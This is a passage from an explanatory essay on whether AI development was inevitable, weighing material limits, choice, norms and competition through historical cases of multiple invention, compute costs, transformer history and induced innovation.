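# What drives AI development: material limits, human choice, norms and competition in how technologies are invented and spread

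## The question and the terms it needs

Historians, economists and philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about what sets the course of technology. Technological determinism is the family of views that technology develops largely by its own logic, shapes society strongly, or both. Constructivism, its main rival, is the view that social groups, interests and decisions determine which technologies succeed and what form they take. Many scholars hold views between the two and disagree about the relative importance of physics and cost, particular decisions, shared norms, and competition between states and firms.

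For artificial intelligence, this old argument is about whether something like today's AI would exist now if people had made different decisions. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) implies that it would. It argues that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses, because physical constraints and economic incentives leave few alternatives. The three write for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. The entrepreneur Luke Drago replied in *Technocalvinism* with examples of decisions that he thinks could have gone differently. Google published the transformer, the neural-network design behind current language models, although publishing it was not the most profitable option. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, with a billion dollars from donors who expected no return. It later released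 ChatGPT, which most people inside the company did not expect to succeed. Drago believes that choices like these brought general AI closer by decades.

### Arrival, timing and form

Whether a technology arrives, when it arrives and what form it takes are separate questions. Barnett and colleagues accept that bans and barriers can delay a technology, and Drago's examples all concern speed. Someone could consistently believe that AI of this kind was bound to come and that a few decisions greatly changed when it came. The main disagreement is about form. Barnett and colleagues expect systems that replace workers outright, while Drago thinks that tools that assist workers could remain competitive.

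A claim that a technology will arrive also needs a date. Drago calls the Mechanize position unfalsifiable, and he has a point about its loosest version, "it will come eventually," because no delay could disprove it. With a date added, as in "it will come within ten years of the chips becoming affordable," the claim could turn out false.

We also need to distinguish the stages of a technology's life. Invention is making a thing work for the first time. Commercial innovation turns it into a product or process that people can use at an affordable cost, and diffusion is its spread among users, firms and countries. In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Robert Heilbroner (1967) used the steam engine to show the gap between invention and commercial innovation. Hero of Alexandria built a small steam engine in antiquity, as an expensive toy. Nobody could build one that produced power economically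 until people could cast large iron cylinders accurately, and even James Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton struggled to make the piston fit.

People who argue about inevitability often treat evidence about one stage as evidence about another. Drago cites Mesoamerican peoples, who put wheels on toys but never built carts, as evidence against the idea that societies converge on the same inventions. Because these peoples invented the wheel but didn't use it for transport, the case counts much more against inevitable use than against inevitable invention. The stages came quickly for language models. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, and diffusion is still under way.

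### What an AI model is made from

A current AI model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer gradually adjusts until the model predicts its training examples well. Building one takes compute (the amount of calculation, and the chips that supply it), data such as text and images, algorithms (the model's design and the procedure for adjusting it), skilled people, and capital to pay for the rest. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) attributes the rise of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, to the combination of suitable algorithms, large data sets and graphics chips. A scaling law is a measured relationship between a model's performance and its compute, data and size. Researchers often measure performance by the loss, a score of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. A simple scaling law has the form L = L₀ + aC⁻ᵇ, where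 L is the loss, C is compute, L₀ is a floor that extra compute cannot lower, and a and b come from fitting a curve to smaller training runs. If b is 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the part of the loss above the floor by about 11%. A funder can therefore estimate a larger model's loss before paying for it, but cannot predict exactly which practical abilities it will have.

Arithmetic can answer part of the counterfactual question. The blogger dynomight asked whether anyone could have trained GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI announced in 2019, on the hardware of 2005. Training it took about 10²¹ arithmetic operations. By November 2005, BlueGene/L, a $290 million supercomputer at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, could perform 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At that rate, training would have taken about 3.6 million seconds, or 41 days. The estimates of GPT-2's compute that dynomight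 collected differ more than tenfold, which gives a range of eight to 103 days, and a real run would have taken longer because no training program keeps a machine at full speed. Even so, the raw compute existed about thirteen years before GPT-2 did.

Other inputs were missing in 2005. Nobody had the transformer or Adam, a procedure now commonly used to adjust parameters. One of dynomight's readers doubted that people could have gathered enough text, given that GPT-2 learned from 40 gigabytes. The laboratory's concern was also nuclear weapons. Dynomight favours the explanation that nobody knew the effort would be worthwhile, and guesses that a civilisation that remembered only that 10²¹ operations are enough to produce a useful text generator would have built one sooner than ours did. The value was hard to see even after the main idea had appeared. Christopher Potts, chair of Stanford's linguistics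 department, told Quanta Magazine (2025) that the transformer paper passed him by, and that a reader would struggle even now to tell from it what was coming.

The gap was much shorter for GPT-4, a later model. Barnett and colleagues infer from the revenue of the chip company NVIDIA that enough compute for a model like it became available around 2020, and they date its training to 2022. The comparison is rough because the earlier figure is based on one exceptional government machine and the later one on the general supply of chips. Still, we would expect a fall like this, from thirteen years to two, if uncertainty about the payoff had been holding people back.

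In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, described the timing of a breakthrough as a window. Some key ideas about training neural networks had little effect for a long time because computation was too expensive. Once computation is cheap enough for any doctoral student to experiment, somebody will probably find the breakthrough. This reasoning sets an early and a late limit on the date but doesn't say how far apart they are. If GPT-2 is any guide, the gap can exceed a decade, which leaves a lot of time for decisions to matter.

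### How the debate developed

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disputes over AI's future are philosophical disagreements about how technology changes more than disagreements about the technology itself. Such disagreements are old. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, credits Karl Marx with starting the modern debate. In *The Poverty of Philosophy* (1847), Marx wrote that "the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord" and that the steam-mill brings the industrial capitalist. A few sentences earlier, he insists that people produce their social relations just as they produce linen, though the line about the mills sounds purely deterministic.

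Marx's remark is about how machines affect society. In the 1920s the American sociologist William Ogburn proposed an explanation of where machines come from. Floyd Allport's 1924 review, *Social Change*, summarises Ogburn's argument that inventions are inevitable because the existing culture supplies the materials and concepts inventors draw on. Ogburn also coined the term "cultural lag", which the Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn* explains as the period of imbalance before the rest of a culture adjusts to a material change.

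By the middle of the century, writing about technology had become more pessimistic. The French thinker Jacques Ellul wrote that technique, by which he meant a whole way of living organised around efficiency, "has become autonomous" (quoted in Andrew Feenberg's *From Essentialism to Constructivism*). The American historian Lewis Mumford wrote of "the Machine", which people serve as cogs. Dafoe groups the political theorist Langdon Winner with them, but the philosopher Ibo van de Poel, in *Three philosophical perspectives on the relation between technology and society*, reads Winner as saying that technology only appears autonomous, because people misconceive it. The subtitle of Winner's 1977 book favours van de Poel's reading, since it presents technology out of control as a theme in political thought.

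Heilbroner had meanwhile worked out a more careful version. He thought the sequence of production technologies was roughly fixed, because each stage depends on knowledge, industrial skill and capital built up in earlier stages. He claimed less about technology's effect on society, which he described with William James's phrase "soft determinism". He thought machines seem to shape history mainly in market societies since about 1700, which freed technical change before they had much means of controlling it.

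In the 1980s sociologists turned against most of this. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker, in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), called for treating both scientific facts and technical artefacts as social constructs, and their school went on to study inventions in detail, group by group. Critics also charged Ellul, Winner and others with relying on empirical claims about technical change that do not hold up, as Philip Brey recounts in *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology*. Van de Poel finds it striking that Bijker's model gives no independent place to what is technically feasible at a given time.

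Winner countered around 2000 that constructivist ideas help to reconstruct choices already made but seem "distinctly impotent" on matters still open. The historian G. Pascal Zachary quotes this passage in *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026). He adds that politicians and AI executives still talk about AI as an outside force, regardless of what scholars prefer.

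Dafoe is part of a later return to studying large-scale patterns, such as the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip or the rise over millennia in the energy that civilisations use. He told 80,000 Hours that scholars who work close to individual people tend to reach constructivist conclusions, while those who study long periods tend to reach determinist ones. He compares this to a community of wave scientists who explain ripples by wind and thrown stones, and who laugh at a colleague for noticing that the water rises with the Moon. They would be wrong to laugh just because he lacks a mechanism. That seems fair, but historians have far less chance to check a pattern, because tides come twice a day and the Industrial Revolution happened once.

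### What people mean by determinism

People who reject determinism are often rejecting different things. In 1990 the political scientist Bruce Bimber distinguished three senses of the term. In the norm-based sense, which fits Ellul, a society lets efficiency and productivity override its other values, so that technology seems to run by itself. Such a society could in principle change its priorities. In the law-like sense, past conditions and the laws of nature allow only one course of events. In the sense of unintended consequences, nobody controls the outcome because nobody foresees it, though history could still take many different courses. Bimber thought that only the law-like sense should be called determinism, and that even Marx was not a determinist in that sense.

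Dafoe's 2015 typology is broader. He treats determinism as a matter of degree, which depends on how far technology develops independently of what people want and how strongly it shapes them. Several of the varieties he described to 80,000 Hours leave considerable room for choice. "Technological politics" covers cases where somebody builds a political aim into a design, such as the straight Parisian boulevards that made it easier for cavalry to reach a riot. "Technological momentum" is the inertia a large system gains from sunk investment, trained people and dependent institutions. He also includes unintended consequences. His own explanation for the large-scale patterns is military and economic competition.

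Van de Poel describes co-evolution as a third position, alongside the views that technology is autonomous and that it is a human product. It holds that technology and society change each other without either fully determining the other, that some aspects of a technology become very hard to change, and that new technologies have effects nobody could have anticipated. Together these produce a dilemma that David Collingridge formulated in 1980. While a technology is still easy to change, people know too little about its effects to steer it well, and by the time they know enough, it has become entrenched. Van de Poel thinks co-evolution describes events best but admits that this is hard to demonstrate. The claim that influence runs both ways is hard to deny, but it is not very informative unless someone specifies which features become hard to change, how soon, and why.

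### Four drivers and what to expect from each

Four proposed drivers recur across these theories. Material conditions are what physics, existing knowledge and cost allow. Human choice means the decisions of particular inventors, firms and funders. Norms are shared ideas, including those written into law, about what people should build or use. Strategic pressure pushes states and firms to build or adopt a technology because a rival that has it would gain an advantage. If one of these drivers dominated, history should look roughly as follows.

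| Dominant driver | Does it arrive? | When? | In what form? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material conditions | Yes, once it is feasible and worth the cost | Soon after the last missing piece, often in several places at once | Similar designs, even among people with no contact |
| Human choice | Only if someone takes it up; some feasible technologies stay unbuilt | Early or late, depending on particular people and funders | Several workable designs, with the winner depending on who backed it |
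| Norms | Not where people widely condemn it, even if it would pay | At different dates in societies with the same knowledge | Whatever users, professions and lawmakers will accept |
| Strategic pressure | Yes, if it gives a rival a real advantage | In bursts during rivalry, sometimes before it makes commercial sense | Rivals copy whatever version works best |

A single event can fit more than one row. Barnett and colleagues note that Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany independently ran jet engines in 1937, and they take such coincidences as a sign that inventions follow once the prerequisites exist. A prerequisite is an earlier technology, material or piece of knowledge without which a later invention cannot be made. But Britain and Germany were also rearming, so strategic pressure might partly explain the coincidence.

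Much also depends on what counts as a material condition. If the term covers only chips, electricity and money, the thirteen years between BlueGene/L and GPT-2 are hard to reconcile with the view that material conditions determine when a technology appears. If it also includes ideas, the transformer was one of the missing conditions, and we need to explain why that idea came in 2017 and not in 2007.

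## Prerequisites and independent invention

An invention cannot come before the things it depends on. Weather forecasting, for example, needed the telegraph, because news of a storm had previously travelled more slowly than the storm. If such dependencies were strict enough, they would explain why the transformer was invented in 2017 rather than 2007, and inventors would determine little except who was first. We can judge how strict they are from the order in which inventions appeared and how often people have independently invented the same thing.

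### Inventions as a graph

The writer Étienne Fortier-Dubois has been building a "historical tech tree", a timeline of major technologies and the links between them. As he describes it in Asterisk, it has more than 1,550 technologies, from stone tools to robotaxis, and more than 1,700 links. Every link runs from an earlier technology to a later one, so the tree is, strictly speaking, a directed acyclic graph. Fortier-Dubois counts something as a technology if people created it on purpose, for a practical end, and gave it some physical form, which rules out democracy and board games. As a working test, he includes an invention if it has its own Wikipedia page and gives people a new capability. He dates each one to its first practical version, which is often a judgment call. For example, a Soviet scientist had a working light-emitting diode in 1927, two American companies reinvented it in 1962,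 and Hewlett-Packard made the first practical displays in 1968.

The graph is weaker evidence for a fixed order than it looks. With about 1.1 links per technology, it must leave out most of what each invention needed, and Fortier-Dubois says that many connections are still missing. Some links also record that one invention inspired another, which doesn't mean the later one needed the earlier one. For example, Samuel Colt's revolver inspired the astronomer Pierre Janssen's "photographic revolver", which he used to photograph Venus crossing the Sun in 1874. Janssen's device inspired Étienne-Jules Marey's photographic gun, which probably inspired the movie camera from Thomas Edison's laboratory.

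Even a complete graph of true prerequisites would give only a partial order of inventions. If one invention needs two others, both must come before it, but either of the two can come first. Prerequisites also set only the earliest possible date for an invention. People in the Middle East were blowing glass about 2,000 years ago, and Egyptians had measured time by flowing water long before that. Yet the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338, a few decades after Europeans built the first fully mechanical clocks. Unless some other prerequisite was missing, the hourglass could have been invented about 1,300 years earlier.

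Heilbroner based his case for a fixed sequence on three observations. Inventors often arrive at the same thing at about the same time, new technology rarely gets far ahead of existing technology, and well-informed people can roughly predict technical capabilities a few decades in advance. The second observation is what we would expect if inventions have prerequisites, and the hourglass doesn't contradict it, since it appeared later than its prerequisites allowed. But a fixed sequence also requires long delays to be rare. If they were common, the order of inventions would depend on which ones people happened to neglect.

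It is hard to prove that an invention came later than it could have. The Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* points out that an invention must be technically possible and have a market. Another essay from The Roots of Progress adds that anyone who thinks an invention could have come much earlier must check every part, material and manufacturing process, because a minor detail can hold it up. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) reports that Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology and construction, tried to check a wide range of inventions systematically, using Anthropic's AI model Claude. He found that most could not have come earlier.

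That is the best support so far for tight dependencies, but hindsight biases the exercise in their favor. Someone looking for a missing material in the history of an invention will usually find one. And if weak demand also counts as a missing condition, it is hard to imagine a delay that would count against the theory.

### Counting coincidences

Multiple invention, in which people or teams independently invent the same thing, looks like a more direct test. If Alexander Graham Bell had died young, we would still have had the telephone, because Elisha Gray brought his own design to the patent office within hours of Bell's.

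The American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published the classic list of parallel discoveries in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922). *Convergence* (Kelly, 2010) describes how they found 148, made between 1420 and 1901, by searching scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks. According to AcaWiki's summary of the paper, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any single inventor.

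Robert Merton, the founder of the sociology of science, collected 264 cases for a 1961 paper and drew a bolder conclusion. He proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in the blog post *Classics in Historiography of Science*), so discoveries made only once need a special explanation. One such explanation is that once somebody publishes, everybody else stops looking. This is often true, but it lets Merton count a discovery with one discoverer as a multiple that publication cut short, so hardly anything could refute him.

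Lawyers care about the question because a patent is supposed to reward inventions that the public would not otherwise get. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, the law professor Mark Lemley argues that the lone genius is largely a fiction. In a passage reproduced by Innovation Toronto, he writes that surveys of hundreds of significant technologies show that two or more teams independently invented almost all of them at nearly the same time. Lemley the relies on existing histories and did not draw a sample and count cases himself.

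Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, measured how often several people worked on the same invention. He started from a Wikipedia timeline of inventions with a profound and lasting effect on history and kept the roughly 190 from 1800 to 1970. For each, he looked for other people who had described a plausible mechanism, seriously tried to build it, or succeeded or nearly succeeded. He found at least one such person for 105 inventions (55%). In 72 cases (38%), more than one person succeeded or came close. For example, seven men in four countries, unknown to each other, discovered stainless steel. Neither percentage varied much over the period or between fields such as chemistry, medicine and electronics.

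Potter had to make many judgments about whether inventions were independent. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways of vulcanising rubber, but Potter does not count them because Hancock seems to have started only after he got a sample of Goodyear's product and worked out how it was made. He does count the physicist Julius Lilienfeld, who patented a transistor in 1926 that he almost certainly could not have built with the materials of the time. Counting Lilienfeld seems right for learning whether somebody else would have had the idea, but it is less helpful for learning whether somebody else would have made it work, which is why the 38% figure matters more for inevitability than the 55% figure.

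Both figures are well below Lemley's "almost all", but they are high enough to make it implausible that the major inventions of the industrial age depended on a few irreplaceable people. Potter's explanation is that inventors face the same well-known problems and have the same parts to work with. For instance, lamps kept setting fire to mines, so many people tried to make a safer one.

These coincidences are weaker evidence about the form an invention will take. Carl Gustaf de Laval built a steam turbine in 1882, and Charles Parsons built a different type in 1884. Counting them as a multiple is reasonable if the question is whether steam turbines would be invented, but we learn very little from that count about whether power stations were bound to use Parsons's type.

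### The ideas nobody found

A list of multiple discoveries leaves out ideas that only one person had or that nobody had. A simple model shows how many ideas that can be. Suppose that many researchers search independently and that each idea has, on average, μ discoverers. If chance alone decides who finds what, the number of discoverers per idea follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly n discoverers is μⁿe^(−μ)/n!. With an average of one, the probability of no discoverer is e⁻¹, or 37%, and the probability of exactly one is the same, which leaves 26% for two or more.

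In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian Derek de Solla Price pictured a thousand blindfolded people each reaching for one of a thousand apples. Some apples end up in several hands, and more than a third stay on the tree. Price noticed that this model fits Merton's cases surprisingly well.

| Independent discoverers | Expected among 1,000 ideas with an average of one discoverer | Merton's cases |
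|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | Unknown |
| One | 368 | Not collected |
| Two | 184 | 179 |
| Three | 61 | 51 |
| Four | 15 | 17 |
| Five | 3 | 6 |
| Six or more | 1 | 11 |

So a list as impressive as Merton's could come from a world that missed more ideas than the list contains. If the model held for Potter's inventions, his 38% would imply an average of about 0.9 successful inventors per idea, and about 41% of comparable ideas would not have been found.

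"Unfound" here means not found in one round of searching. If the search continues at the same intensity, the share still missing falls from 37% to about 14% after a second round and 5% after a third. A high rate of missed ideas is therefore a reason to doubt that ideas are found promptly, but nearly all of them could still be found eventually.

To estimate how long a round lasts, we need rates of independent discovery for ideas in general, not just famous ones. The economist Matt Clancy collected several in *How common is independent discovery?* In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics, and 1.2% said somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the chance of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5%. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied structural biologists, who deposit their models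 of proteins in a shared database before publication. Because the deposits are confidential, they show when two teams were working on the same protein without having copied each other's papers. That happened for 2.9% of proteins. The rate for patents was much lower. Between 1998 and 2014 the US patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, or about 0.02% of successful applications.

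Clancy then asks what would happen if a researcher dropped an idea. If the chance that somebody else publishes it is 3% each year, the chance that nobody has done so after twenty years is 0.97²⁰, or 54%. At 2% a year, it is 67%. So more than half of ordinary ideas would still be unpublished by then. If a typical project takes two years rather than one, the same survey answers imply a lower yearly chance, and the share still unpublished rises to between 74% and 82%.

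The calculation assumes that p stays the same for twenty years. It may well rise as related knowledge accumulates, or fall as researchers move on to other subjects. Cases where politics cut scientists off from each other offer a partial check. During the First World War, citations to papers from enemy countries fell by 85% relative to their pre-war share, and the topics of papers on the two sides drifted steadily apart. In the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole fields that Americans barely worked on. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for twenty years, and had asked everyone in America who might help, when he found that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems. But access to Soviet work did not transform American mathematics as a whole. Clancy suspects that both sides already had the most important results, because these had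 either leaked across or both sides had found them independently.

### Why major inventions are different

The gap between Potter's 38% and Clancy's 2–3% comes mostly from which ideas each of them looked at. People crowd into problems they expect to matter. In Hill and Stein's data, the most popular group of related proteins attracted almost fifty times as many submissions as the typical group. Papers on proteins that several teams solved got 26 citations in five years, against 17 for the others. If a promising idea has a 10% chance each year of occurring to somebody else, only 12% of such ideas would still be missing after twenty years. Clancy concludes that the main ideas in human knowledge would probably have emerged anyway, but that the more minor ones could have been different.

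The old lists of multiple discoveries also overstate inevitability because Ogburn, Thomas and Merton went looking for multiples, and found them mostly among discoveries famous enough to have biographers. Historians rarely record the second person to invent something minor, such as a slightly better hinge, and they can't record inventions that nobody made. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) recognized part of this problem. He wrote that discoveries are inevitable only under certain conditions, which scholars had not yet identified well because the record shows who solved a problem but usually not how many people tried and failed. He worried that if a funding agency paid only one team per problem to avoid duplication, a discovery might no longer be inevitable.

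Merton also had a good answer to the question of genius. He thought that other scientists would eventually have made a great scientist's discoveries, but that it would have taken many people to make them all. On this view, others would probably have done Einstein's work without him, though we can't be sure that enough scientists would have been available to do it.

In Merton's own table, eleven cases have six or more discoverers, while the Poisson model predicts about one, a sign that ideas differ in how many people they attract. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, looked for the same pattern on a much larger scale. From over 40 million journal articles published between 1900 and 2020, they selected 12,564 that had at least 100 citations and scored highly on the disruption index, D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ)/(Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ). Nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the article but none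 of its references, Nⱼ the number that cite both, and Nₖ the number that cite only the references. A high D means that readers stopped going back to the older work. Li and colleagues treated papers as multiples if they displaced the same most-cited reference, as papers by Alan Turing and Alonzo Church both displaced one by Kurt Gödel. They found that some references were displaced far more often than the Poisson model predicts, and they found the same long tail in Merton's cases and in two other collections.

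The long tail fits well with Clancy's account, since a few problems attract many researchers and most do not. It gives less support to the claim in the paper's title, because two papers can supersede the same older work without making the same discovery. Li and colleagues give the double helix as one example, saying that Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling proposed it independently of James Watson and Francis Crick, but Watson and Crick had seen Franklin's data.

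In *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025) show that the index can also be greatly distorted by a single citation between two simultaneous discoverers. In 1964 Peter Higgs, and separately François Englert and Robert Brout, explained how particles could have mass. Higgs cited the other paper, which made his own seem to Build on older work whenever later papers cited both. His paper scored −0.27, but would have scored 0.28 without that citation. A study that keeps only papers above 0.2 would therefore exclude one of the best-known multiples in physics. Kim and colleagues built a different measure from the whole citation network and used it to find likely twins among physics papers. They checked 80 highly cited candidates by hand and found that 34 were independent discoveries and another 30 were the same authors publishing one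 finding twice.

Some important ideas do not look important beforehand. Clancy thinks progress is most fragile for these ideas, because few people are trying to find them. Potter is less worried, because multiples are still common in his list, which includes inventions whose importance became clear only later, such as electrical induction. He calls this weak evidence, since he did not separate these inventions from those that looked important beforehand, and an idea that nobody found cannot appear on a list of historic inventions. The transformer probably belongs with the ideas whose importance was not clear beforehand. Many people were working on machine translation, the problem its inventors tested it on, but very few were looking for a route to general-purpose AI.

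### Ten thousand years of weapons

Multiples can show whether a particular invention had a backup. Another way to test the importance of prerequisites is to ask whether technology in general grows faster where there is more of it to build on. One standard model, which the economist Michael Kremer and others developed, is

dT/dt = kNT

where T is the level of technology, N is the population of the world and k is a constant. More people means more potential inventors, and more existing technology means more parts to combine. If N stays fixed, technology grows exponentially at the rate kN, and a world with twice the population has twice the growth rate. Inventors appear in the equation only as a number.

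In *Rise of the war machines* (2021), Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues tested these ideas on military technology before the Industrial Revolution. They used Seshat, a database of past societies, to follow 35 regions of roughly 100 by 100 kilometres over almost 10,000 years. In that time the regions belonged to 373 polities, from independent villages to empires. The database records which of 46 technologies (such as particular metals, bows, armour and fortifications) each polity had. The researchers combined these records into a single score per region and century, then looked for the conditions in one century that best predicted the score in the next.

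A region's own previous level of technology mattered most. World population also mattered, as the equation predicts. So did the arrival of iron and cavalry, and closeness to the Silk Routes, the trade network that linked the two ends of Eurasia. Regions did better if they shared a language or language family with advanced regions. Farm productivity had a smaller effect, which did not appear in every check.

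A polity's population, territory, sophistication of government, written records, money and infrastructure made no consistent difference. Distance from other regions also had no significant effect after the model accounted for the other variables. Arabia in the early first millennium had virtually no large states, yet around 300 CE it adopted much of the military package common elsewhere in Eurasia, as trade drew it closer to Persia and Rome.

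This counts against the view that rulers determined the course of military technology, at least on a scale of centuries. Together, world population, closeness to the Silk Routes, iron and cavalry, and farm productivity explain about 72% of the variation, even when the model leaves out a region's past level of technology and the levels of culturally related regions. But world population is the same number for every region in a given century, so its effect is hard to separate statistically from that of anything else that was rising worldwide. Turchin and colleagues accept that some related variable might be the true cause.

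Their score also records which technologies a society used, regardless of whether it invented them, copied them or acquired them by being conquered. This seriously limits the score's use as evidence on whether inventions are inevitable. If one people invented the stirrup and forty others copied it, the scores would look much the same as if several peoples had invented it independently.

Turchin and colleagues did not measure competition directly. They interpret the effect of iron and cavalry partly as an arms race, since mounted archers from the steppe gave their neighbours a strong reason to adopt horses, armour and better walls. That is plausible, but iron was also a prerequisite for many weapons, and the Silk Routes carried ideas as well as armies. The researchers leave direct measures, such as the frequency of wars, to future work. The study therefore supports a role for material conditions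 and contact between societies, but does not show how much of either effect came from competition.

### Neural networks and cheap computing

Several researchers independently invented backpropagation, the standard method for training many-layered neural networks. It works out how much each of a network's parameters contributed to an error. Paul Werbos described it for neural networks in the 1970s, David Parker and Yann LeCun each arrived at versions in the mid-1980s, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous in 1986. If any one of them had not worked on it, the field would probably still have had backpropagation before long.

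The method alone was not enough. Deep learning took off only after 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a network now known as AlexNet. They trained it on 1.2 million labelled pictures in under a week, using two graphics cards made for video games. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the training took about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. The Cray-2, the fastest supercomputer of 1985, could perform at most 1.9 × 10⁹ operations a second, so the same training would have taken it about eight years. In this case, the hardware was missing when the method appeared. Once graphics cards were cheap, more than one group used them. In 2011, a Swiss team won a traffic-sign recognition contest with similar networks trained on graphics cards.

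The transformer is a harder case, because the supercomputer BlueGene/L could in principle have trained GPT-2 in 2005. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues offer a possible explanation in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed the period's main innovations from small models and measured how much efficiency they lost. These innovations accounted for less than a factor of ten, and untested innovations might add another factor of less than ten. They then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one piece at a time, and found that the transformer's advantage grew as compute increased. Including this effect, they could explain a gain of nearly 7,000 times, mostly from the switch to transformers.

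If that is right, cheap compute helps people recognize a good idea as well as use it. A researcher who had thought of the transformer in 2007 and tried it on an ordinary computer might have found little reason to prefer it. Something like this may have happened. In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a network design that attracted little attention at the time, much as Lilienfeld's transistor had. Thirty years later, he and two colleagues showed that the design is mathematically equivalent to a simplified transformer.

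Other innovations seem to need less compute. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett (not the Barnett of the Mechanize essay) catalogued 36 algorithmic innovations behind two leading open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He estimated that researchers could have developed about half of them with compute capped at the amount used to train GPT-2, for example, or hardware capped at eight NVIDIA H100 chips. The requirements of innovations that used significant resources doubled each year.

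Compute is a prerequisite for some ideas and not for others, though how strictly it limits research depends on the period. Eight H100s can perform nearly 30 times as many operations a second as BlueGene/L could, though at lower precision, and what counts as a small experiment today was beyond every laboratory in the world in 2005. This makes explanations based on individual brilliance less convincing for AI than for mathematics, and it helps explain why so many methods appeared in the decade after graphics chips became cheap. It does not mean that the transformer had to come in 2017. Several other companies had the hardware to notice its advantages, as Google's researchers did, but none of them had published it.

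### How fast rivals catch up

People who think AI was inevitable often point to how quickly competitors match a leading model. If several companies can build comparable models within months of each other, it seems unlikely that any one of them was essential.

The lag has been short. In November 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, had taken 5 to 22 months to match the best closed ones, depending on the test. A year later, it estimated an average lag of about three months, using an index that combined many tests. The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that the lag fell by that much. The best open-weight models are still some months behind. Sebastian Raschka reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led the open-weight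 models on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's Progress Index on 3 December.

But a follower in AI rarely starts from the same place as the leader. Researchers publish papers and change employers, and anyone can take apart an open-weight model. A company can also train its model on a better model's answers, a technique called distillation, which saves much of the work of finding out how to produce good answers. In Potter's terms, such a follower resembles Hancock working from a sample of Goodyear's rubber.

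Developers can learn from a rival's success that an approach works, even if they copy none of its details. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The company kept the details secret but said that it had trained the model with reinforcement learning, which means rewarding it for good results. Four months later two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot, released their own reasoning models on the same day. Both teams already knew from o1 that a large investment in this approach had succeeded, so the coincidence is less striking than it would look on a list of multiples. If doubt about whether such an investment would succeed delayed GPT-2, as dynomight suspects, this knowledge may have helped them more than any technical detail.

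Copying can save a rival time and seldom slows it down, so the lag between a leader and a follower is roughly the minimum time the follower would have needed alone. The lag does not set a maximum, since a rival that takes four months with a working example might have taken six months without one, or ten years. To estimate the time more closely, historians would need dated records of what each laboratory was trying before its competitors published, similar to the confidential deposits that let Hill and Stein identify true races between biologists. AI companies presumably have such records in code, internal memos and training logs, but they have little reason to share them.

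## Costs and expected returns

Existing knowledge allows many more inventions than anyone has the money to develop, so relative prices, scarcities and expected profits help determine which ones people work on. Economists call this induced innovation. The British economist John Hicks gave the idea its modern form in *The Theory of Wages* (1932), where he argued that when an input such as labour becomes relatively expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it.

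The economist W. E. G. Salter objected in 1960 that a firm wants to cut its total costs, so it gains as much from saving a pound on coal as from saving a pound on wages. Hicks's conclusion therefore needs another assumption, for example that the same research effort could cut any input by the same proportion. Under that assumption, if labour makes up 60% of a firm's costs and fuel 10%, using a tenth less labour saves 6% of total costs, while using a tenth less fuel saves 1%.

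In 1962 the historian H. J. Habakkuk argued that nineteenth-century Americans took up machinery so readily because labour was scarce. Farmland was plentiful, so factory owners had to offer wages that would keep people from farming. But borrowing also cost more in America than in Britain, which made machines expensive too. The incentive to mechanise depends on the price of labour relative to the price of whatever would replace it.

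### British wages and coal

The economic historian Robert Allen applied this reasoning to the Industrial Revolution, arguing in a VoxEU column that it happened in Britain because wages there were high and coal was cheap. CORE Econ's *Technology and the Industrial Revolution* uses Allen's figures to show how unusual this combination was. In the early 1700s, a labourer's daily wage could buy nearly five million British thermal units of energy in Newcastle, between 1.5 and two million in London, and less than half a million in Beijing.

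French experience supports Allen. In 1771 John Holker, an English exile working for the French government, smuggled in a spinning jenny, a machine that let one worker spin many threads at once. The government promoted it, but by the late 1780s France had only 900 jennies, while England had more than 20,000. The government also sponsored an English-style ironworks in Burgundy, with good funding and experienced English engineers, but it failed commercially because coal cost too much.

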